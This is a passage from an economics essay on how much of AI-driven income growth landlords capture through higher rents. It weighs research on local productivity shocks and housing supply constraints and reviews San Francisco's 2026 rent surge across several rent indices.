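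The method makes this result more likely because it assumes a fixed number of workers in the country, so everyone who moves to Houston leaves a home empty somewhere else. It also ignores that people in other cities want more housing when their pay rises, though this omission seems minor. The extra $931 is about 2.4% of what renters earned in 1980. If the income elasticity of housing demand is 0.8 and rents respond to demand as they do on average in the study, the extra demand would add roughly $90 to housing costs. About 7 cents of each extra dollar would then go to housing instead of 5.

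Immigration could matter more, because an engineer who moves to San Jose from Toronto or Bangalore raises rents there without lowering them in any other American city.

Hornbeck and Moretti describe their estimates for other cities as an attempt to find the order of magnitude, so the 38% figure is best read as approximate. It first appeared in their working paper *Who Benefits From Productivity Growth?* (2018). The journal version, *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth* (2024), drops it from the abstract, along with the estimate that the average worker gained 0.5% to 0.6% a year. The emphasis also changed. The working papers' abstracts say that higher living costs largely offset renters' raises, while the published abstract says that local workers gain even after paying more for housing. All of the abstracts report large effects on other cities that mostly help graduates. The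 figures here are from the 2019 version.

### Adding the owners of companies

The two-city model has no profits, so only workers and landowners can gain, which is a poor description of AI companies. Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016), in *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, allow for profits by assuming that some places suit a firm better than others. They point out that California has one in nine American business establishments even though it taxes corporate profits at nearly 10% and neighbouring Nevada has no corporate tax. A technology firm that does much better in Silicon Valley than anywhere else will stay after a modest tax rise, so its owners bear part of the tax.

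A cut in state corporate tax resembles a local productivity gain because it makes producing in the state more profitable. It attracts firms, which hire workers, who need homes. Suárez Serrato and Zidar used changes in state tax rates and in the rules for dividing a company's profits among states, and found that a 1% tax cut raised the number of local establishments by 3% to 4% over ten years. They used the effects on wages, rents, population and the number of establishments to work out who benefited.

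In a comment on Suárez Serrato and Zidar's estimates, Malgouyres, Mayer and Mazet-Sonilhac (2021) pointed out that the firms a tax cut attracts are less productive on average than those already there. They put the firm owners' share of the benefit nearer 25% than 40%. Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2023) accepted the correction but found that it barely changed their main result, and Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2024) added two new ways of measuring profits.

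| Estimate | Firm owners | Workers | Landowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 40% | 30–35% | 25–30% |
| 2023, corrected | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| 2024 | about 50% | 25–40% | 10–25% |

The landowners' share is very uncertain. The abstract of the 2024 paper gives it as 10–15%, a narrower range than in the text. The 27% estimate in the 2023 version has a standard error of 31.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with landowners getting anywhere from none to most of the benefit.

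These shares also compare percentage gains rather than dollar gains. In the 2023 version, a tax cut that lets firms keep 1% more of their profits raises rents by 0.68%, workers' real incomes by 0.88% and profits by 0.96%. The landowners' 27% is 0.68 divided by the sum of the three. But a worker who earns $100 pays only about $30 in rent, so a 0.68% rise gives the landlord 20 cents, while the worker gains 88 cents. In dollars, landowners therefore gain less than a quarter as much as workers, although their headline share is about three quarters of the workers' share.

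Suárez Serrato and Zidar's split and the first column of Hornbeck and Moretti's table both come from comparing places, so neither can measure what happens to rents nationwide. Suárez Serrato and Zidar also use housing rents to stand in for all land income, which leaves out offices. Their work still matters for AI because it shows that much of a local gain can go to company owners, who may live elsewhere.

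### Graduates in expensive cities

AI companies mostly hire graduates, and American graduates have been moving to expensive cities for decades. Moretti (2013), in *Real Wage Inequality*, calculated a separate price index for each city and found that the gap in real pay between college and high school graduates had grown much less since 1980 than the gap in nominal pay. According to the American Economic Association's *Is U.S. income inequality less extreme than it appears?* (2015), differences in living costs account for about a quarter of the increase in the nominal gap between 1980 and 2000.

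That calculation treats high rents as a pure cost, but Rebecca Diamond argued in a 2016 paper that graduates also got better amenities for the rent they paid. Microeconomic Insights' *The causes and consequences of US workers’ diverging locations by skill* explains that industries that wanted more graduates were already concentrated in certain cities. When more graduates arrived, those cities got more restaurants and shops, cleaner air, better schools and less property crime. Graduates valued these improvements more than the extra rent they paid. By Diamond's estimate, the growth in the wage gap between 1980 and 2000 understates the growth in inequality of well-being by at least 30%.

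Moretti and Diamond disagree about how well graduates did, but in both accounts property owners in the cities that attracted them collected more rent. In Diamond's account, tenants pay some of that rent for the company and services that other residents bring, as in George's growing village, rather than for access to higher wages. Workers without degrees have to pay the same higher rents, but they tend to value these amenities less relative to money, and many end up in cheaper cities with fewer of them.

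### AI exposure and pay since 2023

Early research on generative AI mostly covers pay and jobs, and relates only indirectly to rents. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 million job postings from 2018 to 2024 to estimate how exposed the work in each neighbourhood was to AI. Exposure was highest in the core districts. Since 2023, pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods has stagnated while skilled workers have kept arriving, which the researchers attribute to simpler tasks and more competition for jobs.

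If the same thing happened across whole cities, rents could rise even if pay did not, because more people would be looking for homes. The study is weak evidence about housing, though, because job postings give the location of the work and people in Beijing can commute.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Highly exposed occupations had a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable change in employment. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, and top earners saw no significant effect. Edlich and Slok infer that firms are keeping the productivity gains. If so, the affected workers have no raise that landlords could capture through higher rents. The study compares occupations, not cities, so it can't test the effect on rents.

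Research by Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro on earlier information technology found that local housing prices help determine which jobs disappear and where, according to the American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026). One plausible reason is that employers in expensive cities have to pay more for the same routine work, so software saves them more. If so, high rents would lead employers to replace some of the workers who pay those rents, which would limit how far landlords could raise them.

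Property markets also depend on more than jobs. The property company JLL, which has a stake in the subject, says in *AI driving deep divergence across real estate markets* that new supply and the wider economy can offset, delay or amplify AI's effect on jobs. Tozer (2026), in *Are Data Centers Worsening America's Housing Crisis?*, finds that data centres' effects on housing vary widely with location and local market conditions.

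### From factories to AI companies

Manufacturing employed 20 million Americans in the period Hornbeck and Moretti studied, and each new factory job led to about 1.6 other local jobs within 10 years and 2.2 within 20. AI companies employ far fewer people. If they added 20,000 jobs in one metropolitan area and the 20-year multiplier applied, the area would gain about 64,000 jobs, including those 20,000. Hornbeck and Moretti estimate that San Jose's 16.4% productivity gain in the 1980s attracted more than 360,000 workers by 2000. Judged by headcount alone, such an AI boom would put much less pressure on rents.

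But AI staff can spend much more per person. Many also own shares in their employer, and the study's earnings figures exclude gains on shares people haven't sold. A few very rich buyers can push up prices at the top of the market without the large inflow of people seen in factory cities. Ludden (2026), in *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'*, reports soaring home prices and rents in San Francisco.

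Graduates are more willing to move than other workers. A 1% gain in manufacturing productivity raised a city's graduate workforce by 5.82% over 20 years, compared with 3.23% for workers with a high school education or less. Because so many graduates came, their pay didn't have to rise as much. Graduates who rented gained less than other renters, and Hornbeck and Moretti couldn't distinguish their gain from zero. AI companies recruit from this mobile group, so landlords in an AI centre will probably take a larger share of a typical employee's raise than they did in the average factory city.

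Manufacturing growth also narrowed local inequality, because less educated workers stayed put and got bigger percentage raises. AI companies hire few such workers directly, so a cleaner or bus driver in an AI centre gains mainly from extra local spending and still has to pay the higher rent.

Housing is also hard to build in AI centres. In the half of factory cities where housing supply responded less, a 1% productivity gain raised rents by 2.3%, compared with 1.2% in the others, though the difference isn't statistically significant. If pay still rose by 1.45%, higher rents alone would take about 52% of a renter's raise in the less responsive cities, and all local price rises would take 89%. With these numbers, the claim that rents absorb most of the gains is close to true for tenants in those cities.

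AI may raise productivity in most cities at once, because law firms, hospitals and shops everywhere can buy the same AI services. People would then have little reason to move, and a comparison between cities would show little effect on rents even if rents were rising everywhere. The household formula and the national accounts are better for estimating the effect in that case.

The factory studies also assume that higher productivity makes employers want more workers. AI might instead let a company produce more with fewer people. People could then leave a city whose firms were becoming more productive, and its rents could fall while its companies' profits rose. AI could also weaken the effect of migration on pay elsewhere. In the two-city example, people in the other city got a raise partly because their colleagues had moved away and employers competed for those who remained. If AI can fill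 the vacancies, that raise disappears, although lower rents would still help tenants.

If the boom cities are harder to build in than the cities people leave, landowners as a group come out ahead. If the rent response were 2.3% instead of 1.47%, and the direct effect on renters' housing costs rose in proportion with nothing else changed, housing would take about 20 cents of each extra dollar that renters earned nationwide, instead of 5. The share would be higher still if a lack of homes kept people from moving to the boom cities, because rents elsewhere would then fall by less. The estimate depends on how much building limits raise rents, which economists dispute.

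## Whether limits on building decide who gains

Most housing economists think limits on building are the main reason homes cost so much in cities such as San Francisco and Boston. In their view, rising demand mostly raises prices where building is difficult and mostly adds homes where it is easy, so how easily a city can add homes determines how much of a productivity gain goes to its landowners. In 2025, three economists, two of them at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, challenged this view. They found that American cities rated as hard to build in had responded to rising incomes in almost the same way as cities rated as easy.

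### The standard view

Albert Saiz (2010) produced the best-known estimates of housing supply elasticity for American metropolitan areas. He used satellite data to measure how much land around each city is under water or too steep to build on, and combined this with an index of local building rules. The average elasticity is 1.51 in the more constrained half of the cities and 3.56 in the less constrained half.

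In the earlier household example, a 10% rise in incomes made people want 8% more housing at unchanged prices. With Saiz's averages, prices would then rise 3.8% and the amount of housing 5.7% in the more constrained cities, compared with 1.9% and 6.8% in the others. On the standard view, therefore, prices would rise twice as much in the more constrained cities, while the amount of housing would grow only modestly less.

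Joseph Gyourko, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai (2013) used the same idea to explain why home prices in a few places have risen so much more than elsewhere since 1950. They call these places superstar cities, meaning attractive cities where it is hard to add homes. As the number of rich households in the country grows, more of them compete for those homes and outbid poorer residents. Prices in a superstar city can therefore rise even if its own companies become no more productive. If AI makes people rich in many parts of the country, property owners in these cities could gain even from wealth created elsewhere.

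### Output lost to building limits

Building limits could also make a country poorer by keeping people out of its most productive cities. Hsieh and Moretti (2019), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, estimated this loss with a spatial equilibrium model of 220 metropolitan areas. They concluded that housing limits in places like New York and the San Francisco Bay Area had lowered American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. In their main simulation, giving New York, San Jose and San Francisco the building rules of the median American city raises GDP in 2009 by 3.7%.

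These two figures are inconsistent, as the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib in 2021. Growth of 1.084% a year instead of 0.795% makes output about 14% higher after 45 years, not 3.7%. Hsieh and Moretti accepted the correction, which made their result larger.

Greaney (2026) made a more damaging critique in a comment on the paper in the same journal. He found errors in the computer code, and once these were fixed, relaxing the rules lowered output in the model. He also found that the results depended on the unit used to count people.

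Lecture slides by Takahashi (2025) show that the effect of looser building rules in the model depends on the units used for population. The model sets the price of housing in a city equal to a constant multiplied by the city's population raised to a power, γ, which is larger where building is harder. Relaxing the rules lowers γ and leaves the constant unchanged. Suppose γ falls from 1 to 0.5 in a city of 4 million people. If the model counts people in millions, the price halves. If it counts them in thousands, the price falls by 98%. Hsieh and Moretti set the national population to one, so each city's population is a fraction. For a city with 3% of the population, the same change makes housing almost six times as expensive. This is probably why looser rules reduced output in the corrected code.

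Greaney solved this by measuring each city's population relative to its 1970 level, so that the units cancel out. With this change, relaxing the rules raises output by about a hundredth of the original estimate. The housing researcher Salim Furth puts the gain at 0.02% of GDP in *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (Market Urbanism, 2023). Furth explains that in this kind of model, each person who moves lowers wages in the new city and raises them in the old one, which leaves little net gain. The model also leaves out the benefits of clustering, such as engineers learning from one another.

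Hsieh replied in a negative referee report, which Caplan published on Bet On It. According to Market Urbanism, Hsieh argues that Greaney ignores economy-wide effects that make the units irrelevant, but the reply doesn't address the alleged coding errors. A reader of Caplan's blog made a rough estimate that if looser rules led 5% of Americans to move to places where they earned 5% more, GDP would rise by 0.25%. That is over ten times Greaney's figure and about a fifteenth of the original one.

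The 36% estimate is no longer reliable, and the true loss of output may be small. But limits on building can transfer a lot of money from tenants to landlords even if they barely change GDP.

### How cities responded to rising incomes

Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth Across U.S. Cities*, tested the standard view directly. They collected data on about 300 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2020 and ranked them by four measures of how hard it is to build:

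- Saiz's elasticities
- a newer set of elasticities that Nathaniel Baum-Snow and Lu Han estimated from neighbourhood data
- the Wharton index of land-use regulation
- land's share of property values

For each measure, they split the cities at the median. They then estimated how much faster prices, rents, the number of homes and population grew in cities where total income (average income multiplied by population) grew faster.

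The table gives their results for Saiz's measure. Each number is the extra annual growth, in percentage points, that went with one extra percentage point of annual income growth.

| | More constrained cities | Less constrained cities |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Rents | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Number of homes | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Population | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Dividing the response of homes by the response of prices gives an estimate of supply elasticity. This is the percentage increase in homes for each 1% rise in price. The estimate is 1.16 for the more constrained cities and 1.22 for the others. Each has a standard error of about 0.2, so the data are hard to reconcile with Saiz's gap of about 2 between the two groups. The regulation index gave the widest gap, 0.98 against 1.38, but even that could easily be chance.

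The results for prices and homes barely changed when Louie and colleagues went back to 1980, used four groups instead of two, or dropped cities that were hardly growing. They also tried changes in demand that should be unrelated to how easy it is to build, one set from cities' weather and mix of industries and another from the switch to remote work after 2019. With the first set, the supposedly constrained cities were more responsive in six of eight comparisons. The estimated elasticities were also lower overall, between 0.3 and 0.8.

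One version of the analysis used each city's exact score on Saiz's measure instead of putting cities into groups. It implied that giving San Francisco the same supply elasticity as Houston would have lowered San Francisco's house prices by only about 4% over the 20 years.

San Francisco and Houston illustrate this argument. Between 2000 and 2020, real house prices rose 2.4% a year in San Francisco and 1% in Houston, while real income per person rose 2.2% and 0.8% a year, respectively. In both cities, prices grew slightly faster than incomes, as one would expect if builders in the two places responded equally.

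Supply can still affect prices. In their *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), Louie and colleagues write that a new technique that made construction much cheaper would lead to more homes and lower prices. They also accept that rules can restrict building in particular neighbourhoods, but suggest that people and builders may respond by going elsewhere in the same metropolitan area. San Francisco was already much more expensive than Houston in 2000, and their comparison of growth after that can't show how much of the existing gap came from limits on building.

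### Richer people or more people

The San Francisco Fed's *Housing Affordability and Housing Demand* (2026), by Louie, Mondragon, Wieland and Rami Najjar, points to another possible reason cities differ, which is whether their growth comes from higher average income or from more people. Across 321 metropolitan areas, house prices rose about one for one with average income, but growth in average income had almost no connection with the number of homes. The number of homes followed population instead, and in about 85% of the areas it grew faster than population.

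Their explanation is that American households are already small, so richer people mostly don't want a second home in the same city. They want a better kitchen or a better neighbourhood, and they bid up the price of good locations without creating much need for new homes. A city that attracts many middle-income workers does need more homes, and builders supply them. In this account, San Francisco grew through rising incomes, while Houston grew by attracting middle-income workers.

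The February 2026 revision of the main paper adds this distinction between the quality and the number of homes. *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets*, a follow-up by Louie, Mondragon and colleagues (2026), argues that a city has no single supply elasticity, because supply differs at each level of quality. It also argues that a high land share doesn't show that building is constrained.

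Landowners gain no less under this account. If rich people compete for homes near the ocean or near other rich people, most of what they pay is for the location, and that money goes to the landowner. So economists on both sides can agree that a San Francisco landowner did very well but disagree about whether new building rules would have changed that.

Rising house prices may also overstate the increase in tenants' costs. In the table above, rents responded to income growth a little over half as much as prices did. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025), who defend the standard view, accept a similar finding by Raven Molloy and others that in the most expensive American markets, rents often aren't rising much while prices are climbing relative to rents. Buyers there may expect higher rents later or accept a lower return. Either way, owners gain through higher home values, and current tenants bear less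 of the cost than those values suggest.

### Objections

The most common objection is that total income isn't a clean measure of demand, because it includes population, and building limits keep people out. Michael Wiebe argued in a 2025 comment that this makes the results uninformative. Writing on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner compared the mistake to saying that Europeans use less petrol because they have small cars, when high petrol taxes are part of the reason they have small cars. Sumner thinks few people have moved to California lately because homes there are so expensive, so slow population growth there isn't a sign of weak demand.

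Louie and colleagues agree that building limits slow population growth, but argue that their test still works. When demand surges in a city that limits building, few people can move in, so total income grows less than it would elsewhere. But prices still rise a lot and few new homes appear, so researchers can detect the limit by comparing the growth in homes with the growth in prices. They also repeated the analysis with income per person and with population separately, and again found no meaningful difference between the groups.

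That reply seems right to me about demand, but the test can still fail if something else changes supply. For that to happen, builders in San Francisco would have had to become more efficient than builders in Austin just when San Francisco's income was growing fast. Louie and colleagues know of nobody who has claimed this.

Wiebe also pointed out that they treat every city in a group as having the same elasticity. *Group-Specific Bias in IV Estimates of Housing Supply Elasticity* (2025) tested whether this matters by simulating 300 cities with elasticities like Saiz's. When a city's elasticity was unrelated to its income growth, the method estimated 1.43 for the constrained group, whose true average was 1.51, and 3.32 for the other, whose true average was 3.59. The two are weakly related in the real data, so the method would have found a large gap if there had been one.

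Furth also objected that prices grew more slowly in the less constrained cities at every level of income growth. With Saiz's measure, the difference was almost 0.9 percentage points a year, enough to leave prices in the more constrained cities about 19% higher after 20 years. Rents there ended up about 8% higher. Furth thinks this looks like the effect of building limits.

In their *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie and colleagues argue that if easier building had held prices down, the less constrained cities should also have added more homes, but they didn't. The standard explanation would hold only if some unrelated force had added about 0.9% a year to the housing stock in the less constrained cities and taken about 1.1% a year from the others, when the average housing stock grew only 1% a year. They think it more likely that the constrained cities became more desirable in ways that price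 indexes don't capture.

This is the weakest part of their case, because they don't measure that desirability directly. But the cause of the extra 19% matters less than its size for who gains, because owners in the constrained cities received it whether it came from building limits or from the weather.

Furth also thought the study should concentrate on the largest and most constrained cities, where the standard view is most plausible. Louie and colleagues reply that they found the same pattern among large cities and among the most constrained quarter of cities. They add that New York, San Francisco, Boston and Los Angeles are unusual in other ways, because each is the centre of a very profitable global industry.

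Finally, Furth suggested that supply elasticities might be similar because most places now have similar building rules. Louie and colleagues accept that this is possible, but say it would mean the standard measures of regulation are wrong. Glaeser and Gyourko have argued that rules have tightened almost everywhere.

### Whether building is now difficult everywhere

The housing analyst Kevin Erdmann develops that possibility furthest in *GIGO from the San Francisco Fed*. He accepts that supply conditions have been similar across the country but thinks they have been similarly bad. He argues that zoning had made it almost impossible to add apartment buildings in most American cities long before 2008, and that builders got around this by putting up cheap houses on the outskirts. Banks then became much stricter about mortgages after the financial crisis, and that kind of building collapsed too.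 Erdmann estimates that each year since, the country has produced 2 million potential new households and had the capacity to build 1 million homes.

Even when the country as a whole can't add many homes, a city can still get more by paying builders more than other cities do. Construction then follows demand, and every city looks equally responsive.

Erdmann also objects to using averages for whole metropolitan areas. If a shortage adds $100,000 to the value of every plot, a $100,000 home doubles in price and a $1 million home goes up by 10%. Poorer residents therefore pay the most relative to their income, and many leave. Their departure raises the average income of those who remain, so some of the income growth that seems to push up prices results from high prices.

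Louie and colleagues don't seem to have replied to Erdmann, but some of their earlier results bear on his argument. They also found no difference between constrained and unconstrained cities from 1980 to 2000, when, according to Erdmann, supply outside a few coastal cities was still very responsive. That finding counts against the mortgage explanation. Their remote-work comparison covers only 2019 to 2023, when Erdmann would expect no difference anyway. Their results do less to answer his point about averages, because all their data are for metropolitan areas.

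### Places that built more

In 2016, Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips (2023) estimate that this led to permits for about 22,000 additional homes within five years, roughly 4% of the city's housing. Greenaway-McGrevy compared Auckland's rents with those of a weighted mix of other New Zealand towns that had followed a similar path before 2016. Six years after the change, rents for three-bedroom homes were 26% to 33% lower than this comparison predicted.

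That effect is surprisingly large for 4% more homes. With the price elasticity of 0.6 used earlier, 4% more homes would lower rents by about 7%. Some of the estimated gap probably has another cause, such as unusually fast rent growth in the other towns. Cameron Murray and Tim Helm dispute even the construction figure, because it depends on how much Auckland would have built without the reform.

Auckland's reform gave owners of small houses on large plots the right to build several homes, and the prices of these properties rose relative to those of sites that already held dense housing. Looser rules can therefore lower rents and still give some owners a windfall.

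Rents in Austin fell after a lot of new housing opened at once. House prices there had grown faster than average income between 2000 and 2020, according to the San Francisco Fed, despite the city's reputation for easy building. Many people moved to Austin during the pandemic, and rents jumped. Developers responded with one of the biggest apartment booms in the country, and by early 2025 asking rents were about a fifth below their 2023 peak, according to the property company Redfin. Demand had also cooled, so new building doesn't explain the whole drop. But an estimate of Austin's supply elasticity made in 2022, before the new apartments opened, would have been much too low.

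Studies of single buildings find smaller effects. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed (2023) found that new apartment buildings in low-income areas lowered nearby rents by about 6%. Xiaodi Li (2022) found that in New York, a 10% increase in the number of homes within 500 feet lowered rents by about 1%. Louie and colleagues note that not every such study finds a reduction.

These findings are compatible with theirs because a study of new buildings measures how far rents fall when homes are added, while their test measures how many homes are built when prices rise. They see a closer parallel in studies of zoning changes. Yonah Freemark (2023) reviewed those studies and found mixed and generally modest effects on construction and prices. However, many zoning reforms are small, while Auckland's was large.

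### What each view implies for the absorbed share

The household formula estimates how much of an income gain would go to higher payments for existing housing under each of these views. The table keeps the earlier illustrative numbers (a housing budget of 30%, an income elasticity of 0.8 and a price elasticity of 0.6) and changes only the supply elasticity.

| View | Supply elasticity | Absorbed share |
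|---|---|---|
| Standard view, less constrained cities | 3.56 | 6% |
| Standard view, more constrained cities | 1.51 | 11% |
| Louie and colleagues, estimates from income growth | 0.9–1.4 | 12–16% |
| Louie and colleagues, estimates from weather and industries | 0.3–0.8 | 17–26% |
| Erdmann, if the country can add almost no homes | close to 0 | up to 40% |

If the standard view is right, landowners' share depends on where the growth happens. In an AI boom, residents of a city where building is easy would lose about half as much of their raise to landowners as residents of a city where building is hard, and looser rules could reduce the share lost in the second city. If Louie and colleagues are right, the share is much the same everywhere, and it is higher than Saiz's numbers imply. Their result is more worrying for tenants than the standard view, because it would mean that housing responds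 to demand only moderately even in Texas. It is sometimes read, however, as showing that building limits are harmless.

Their elasticities probably understate the response because they measure only the number of homes, not improvements in size or quality. A fuller measure would lower the absorbed shares in the third and fourth rows.

The views differ more over a long period of growth, because with these numbers housing's share of budgets shrinks only if the supply elasticity is above 1. Saiz's averages are above 1 for both groups of cities, but Louie and colleagues' estimates straddle 1 or fall below it. On the latter estimates, if AI raised incomes several times over, housing might take a growing share of each additional dollar.

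Erdmann's case is different because a shortage of builders is what limits construction, and the country can train more of them. The 40% figure would be temporary unless zoning kept blocking apartments after the builders returned.

These shares all assume that everyone gets the same percentage raise. The San Francisco Fed reports that American house prices followed average income closely from 1975 to 2024, while median income fell behind after 2000. If AI raises a city's average income by 10% and all the gains go to its highest earners, a household that earns $60,000 a year and pays $18,000 of it in rent gets no raise. It would still pay $1,800 more a year if its rent also followed average income. The increase would probably be smaller, because rents have risen less than house prices.

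## Rents and land prices where the AI boom is happening

San Francisco is the best place to test the local version of the claim because much of the AI industry is there. The city has over 40% of open AI jobs in the United States, according to Hong (2026) in *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased about a million square feet of offices in two years. The median asking rent for a one-bedroom apartment reached $4,430 in October, 26.2% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the rental site Zumper in La Vie Zine's *San Francisco rents soar 26% to record heights* (2026).

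### The last boom and this one

Zumper's median rent for a one-bedroom apartment in San Francisco rose 13.9% in a year to $3,530 during the technology boom of the mid-2010s, according to KQED's *A San Francisco One-Bedroom Costs ... How Much?*. It reached a record $3,720 in June 2019 (The Real Deal, 2025). When the pandemic let office workers live elsewhere, rents in the city dropped by roughly a quarter within a year. They rose by more than 10% in 2022, according to RealPage's *San Francisco Apartment Market Leads the Nation for Rent Growth*, but in October 2025 the median was $3,510, still lower than six years earlier (GlobeSt, 2025). It passed $4,000 for the first time in spring 2026, according to Zumper's *National Rent Report*.

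These records are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between mid-2019 and autumn 2025 alone, so the 2019 record is worth at least $4,700 in today's money. In real terms, a new tenant in October 2026 paid less than one who signed a lease in June 2019. Rents have risen very fast in 2026, but so far the increase has mostly reversed landlords' pandemic losses.

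### Why the rent indices disagree

San Francisco's rents have risen between 6% and 27% in a year, depending on the index. Zumper's figure and the listing average in Trulia's *What's the average rent in San Francisco, CA?* (2026) are near the top of that range. The increases are much smaller in Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026), CoStar Group's *Apartments.com Releases Multifamily Rent Growth Report for November 2026* (2026), and the Zillow index described in Ng's *Housing demand finds a new home in rentals, up 19.2%* (2026).

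| Index | Area | Month (2026) | Change in a year | Same index, whole US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trulia, average of all listings | City | August | +26.7% | – |
| Zumper, median one-bedroom | City | October | +26.2% | +0.5% |
| Apartment List | City | May | +16.9% | −1.5% |
| Apartments.com | San Francisco market, without the East Bay or San Jose | November | +12.9% | +1.6% |
| Zillow | Metropolitan area | September | +11.8% | +2.7% |
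| Apartment List | Metropolitan area | May | +6.3% | −1.5% |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from the different areas they cover. Apartment List uses the same method for the city and the metropolitan area, but its figure for the city is almost three times as high. The metropolitan area includes Hayward, where rents fell 1.7%.

Average rent can also rise because the mix of homes on the market changes. In August the average apartment on Trulia cost $3,961 a month and the average house $5,300. If 60% of listings are apartments and 40% are houses, the overall average is about $4,500. If those proportions reverse, it rises 6% to about $4,760, even though no landlord has raised a rent. Apartment List avoids this problem by tracking the same homes from one lease to the next. Zumper's data come mostly from newer, larger buildings, as SFist (2026) points out, and well-paid newcomers are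 especially likely to rent there.

17% is probably a better estimate than 26% of rent growth for a typical apartment in the city. Across the region, rents grew somewhere between 6% and 12%. Even 6% is well above the national rate.

### Tenants who stay

Only new tenants pay asking rents. *List Rents* (2017), by the Bay Area's transport planning agency, MTC, explains that sitting tenants usually pay less where rents are rising fast. Rent control makes that gap unusually wide in San Francisco. In most apartment buildings built before mid-1979, the city caps a sitting tenant's annual rent increase at 60% of inflation. The cap was 1.4% for the year from March 2025. Once the tenant leaves, the landlord can charge the next one the market rent.

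Suppose a tenant in one of these buildings paid $3,000 a month in 2025 and pays $3,042 now, while the apartment next door rents for $4,430. The landlord would collect about $16,700 more a year if the tenant left. Rent control therefore lets existing tenants keep money that would otherwise go to the landlord, but it gives the landlord a strong reason to want them to leave.

Eviction notices in San Francisco rose 44% in a year by the city Rent Board's count (Main Street Independent, *San Francisco eviction notices rise 44% as AI boom reshapes rents*, 2026). In August they were still below the peaks of the two previous technology booms (星島日報, *AI熱潮帶旺地產市場 房租大漲租客憂被逐*, 2026, in Chinese). Over two thirds of San Franciscans rent, and in September Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a "rent emergency" (Gilman, *Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom*, 2026). Landlords can save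 up permitted rent increases that they skipped in earlier years, and can pass on the cost of building improvements. A measure would limit the increases from these two sources to 10% a year (La Vie Zine, *San Francisco rent emergency*, 2026).

Many tenants outside rent control have less protection. Hong interviewed a Meta engineer earning nearly $200,000 who shares a $4,600 apartment south of the city. The engineer's rent had just gone up 9.9%.

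### Few new homes

San Francisco's apartment vacancy rate fell to 3.7% in the second quarter from 4.9% a year earlier, according to CRE Daily's *San Francisco Apartment Rents Surge Past Pre-Pandemic Highs*. Apartment List's *National Rent Report* gives a national rate of 6.9%, though the two sources may measure vacancy differently.

Developers completed at least 4,500 homes a year in San Francisco between 2016 and 2021, according to The Real Deal's *Home building in San Francisco dwindles to a 12-year low* (2024). The city gained only about 1,600 in 2024 (The Frisc, 2025) and 2,669 in 2025. The 2025 total added less than 1% to the city's stock of a little over 400,000 homes, while rents were rising by double-digit percentages.

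Planning permission is only one of the obstacles to building homes in San Francisco. The city's development pipeline held 74,121 homes at the end of 2025, according to the San Francisco Planning Department's *2025 Q4 Housing Development Pipeline*. In August 2025, more than 20,000 apartments had approval but weren't going ahead, which The Real Deal's *Tariffs, rising costs delay construction of 20K units in San Francisco* (2025) attributes to inflation, city fees, scarce materials and tariffs. A vacant site is worth little while the finished building would sell for less than it costs to build. Owners of existing buildings therefore gain from higher rents first, and owners of vacant land gain only once construction is profitable again.

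If rents rise enough for builders to start on those 20,000 apartments, the apartments would add about 5% to the city's housing. With the price elasticity of 0.6 used earlier, that would lower rents by about 8%, roughly half of the past year's increase as measured by Apartment List.

National rents, by contrast, fell for over three years by Apartment List's measure and only started rising again in October 2026. Developers finished more than 600,000 apartments in 2024, the most since 1986, as McBride (2026) notes in *Asking Rents have Bottomed*. Zillow's index of renter demand, which Ng reports, rose 66.9% in a year in San Francisco and 49.3% in Austin. Rents rose 11.8% in San Francisco but only 0.7% in Austin, where many new apartments had recently opened. Whatever the long-run difference between the two cities, Austin's landlords have so far gained very little from the surge in demand.

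### How much of the rise AI explains

The location of the rent increases fits the AI explanation. Competition for apartments is fiercest in Mission Bay and SoMa, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices, according to CRE Daily. Across the bay in Oakland, a one-bedroom apartment costs about $2,000, half as much as in San Francisco, and home prices are stagnant (ABC7 San Francisco, *AI wealth ignites San Francisco home prices while Oakland stagnates*, 2026). Some AI start-ups have leased luxury apartments for their staff or offered them large rent stipends, so some of these companies' money goes very directly to landlords (Paoli, *AI startups are leasing luxury apartments in San Francisco for staff*, 2025).

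Other causes also pushed rents up. A local estate agent quoted in KTVU's *San Francisco rent prices have surged 13% since 2024* blames both AI and employers' orders to return to the office, and many of those employers have nothing to do with AI. Mortgage rates also rose above 7.2% in October, which kept would-be buyers across the country renting, as Carbonaro (2026) explains in *US rents rise for first time in more than three years*. And the AI boom was already well under way in 2025, when rents in the metropolitan area grew only 1.9%, according to Yardi Matrix's *San Francisco Multifamily Market Report* (2026), and employment there shrank by 0.5%.

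Subtracting national rent growth from San Francisco's gives a rough upper limit on AI's effect there. Apartments.com reports growth of 12.9% in San Francisco and 1.6% nationally, so local causes together added about 11 percentage points. AI is probably the largest of them, because employers had been calling people back to the office for several years, but the sharpest rent increases came in 2026, when AI companies were hiring fast and their staff were getting rich. However, the lack of new homes determined how much of that demand went into rents, so we can't attribute a fixed number of those 11 points to AI.

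In San Francisco's office market, by contrast, Hong reports that 34.4% of space was vacant at the end of 2025. With so much empty space, AI companies could expand quickly, and office owners probably couldn't charge them high rents.

### Share sales and house prices

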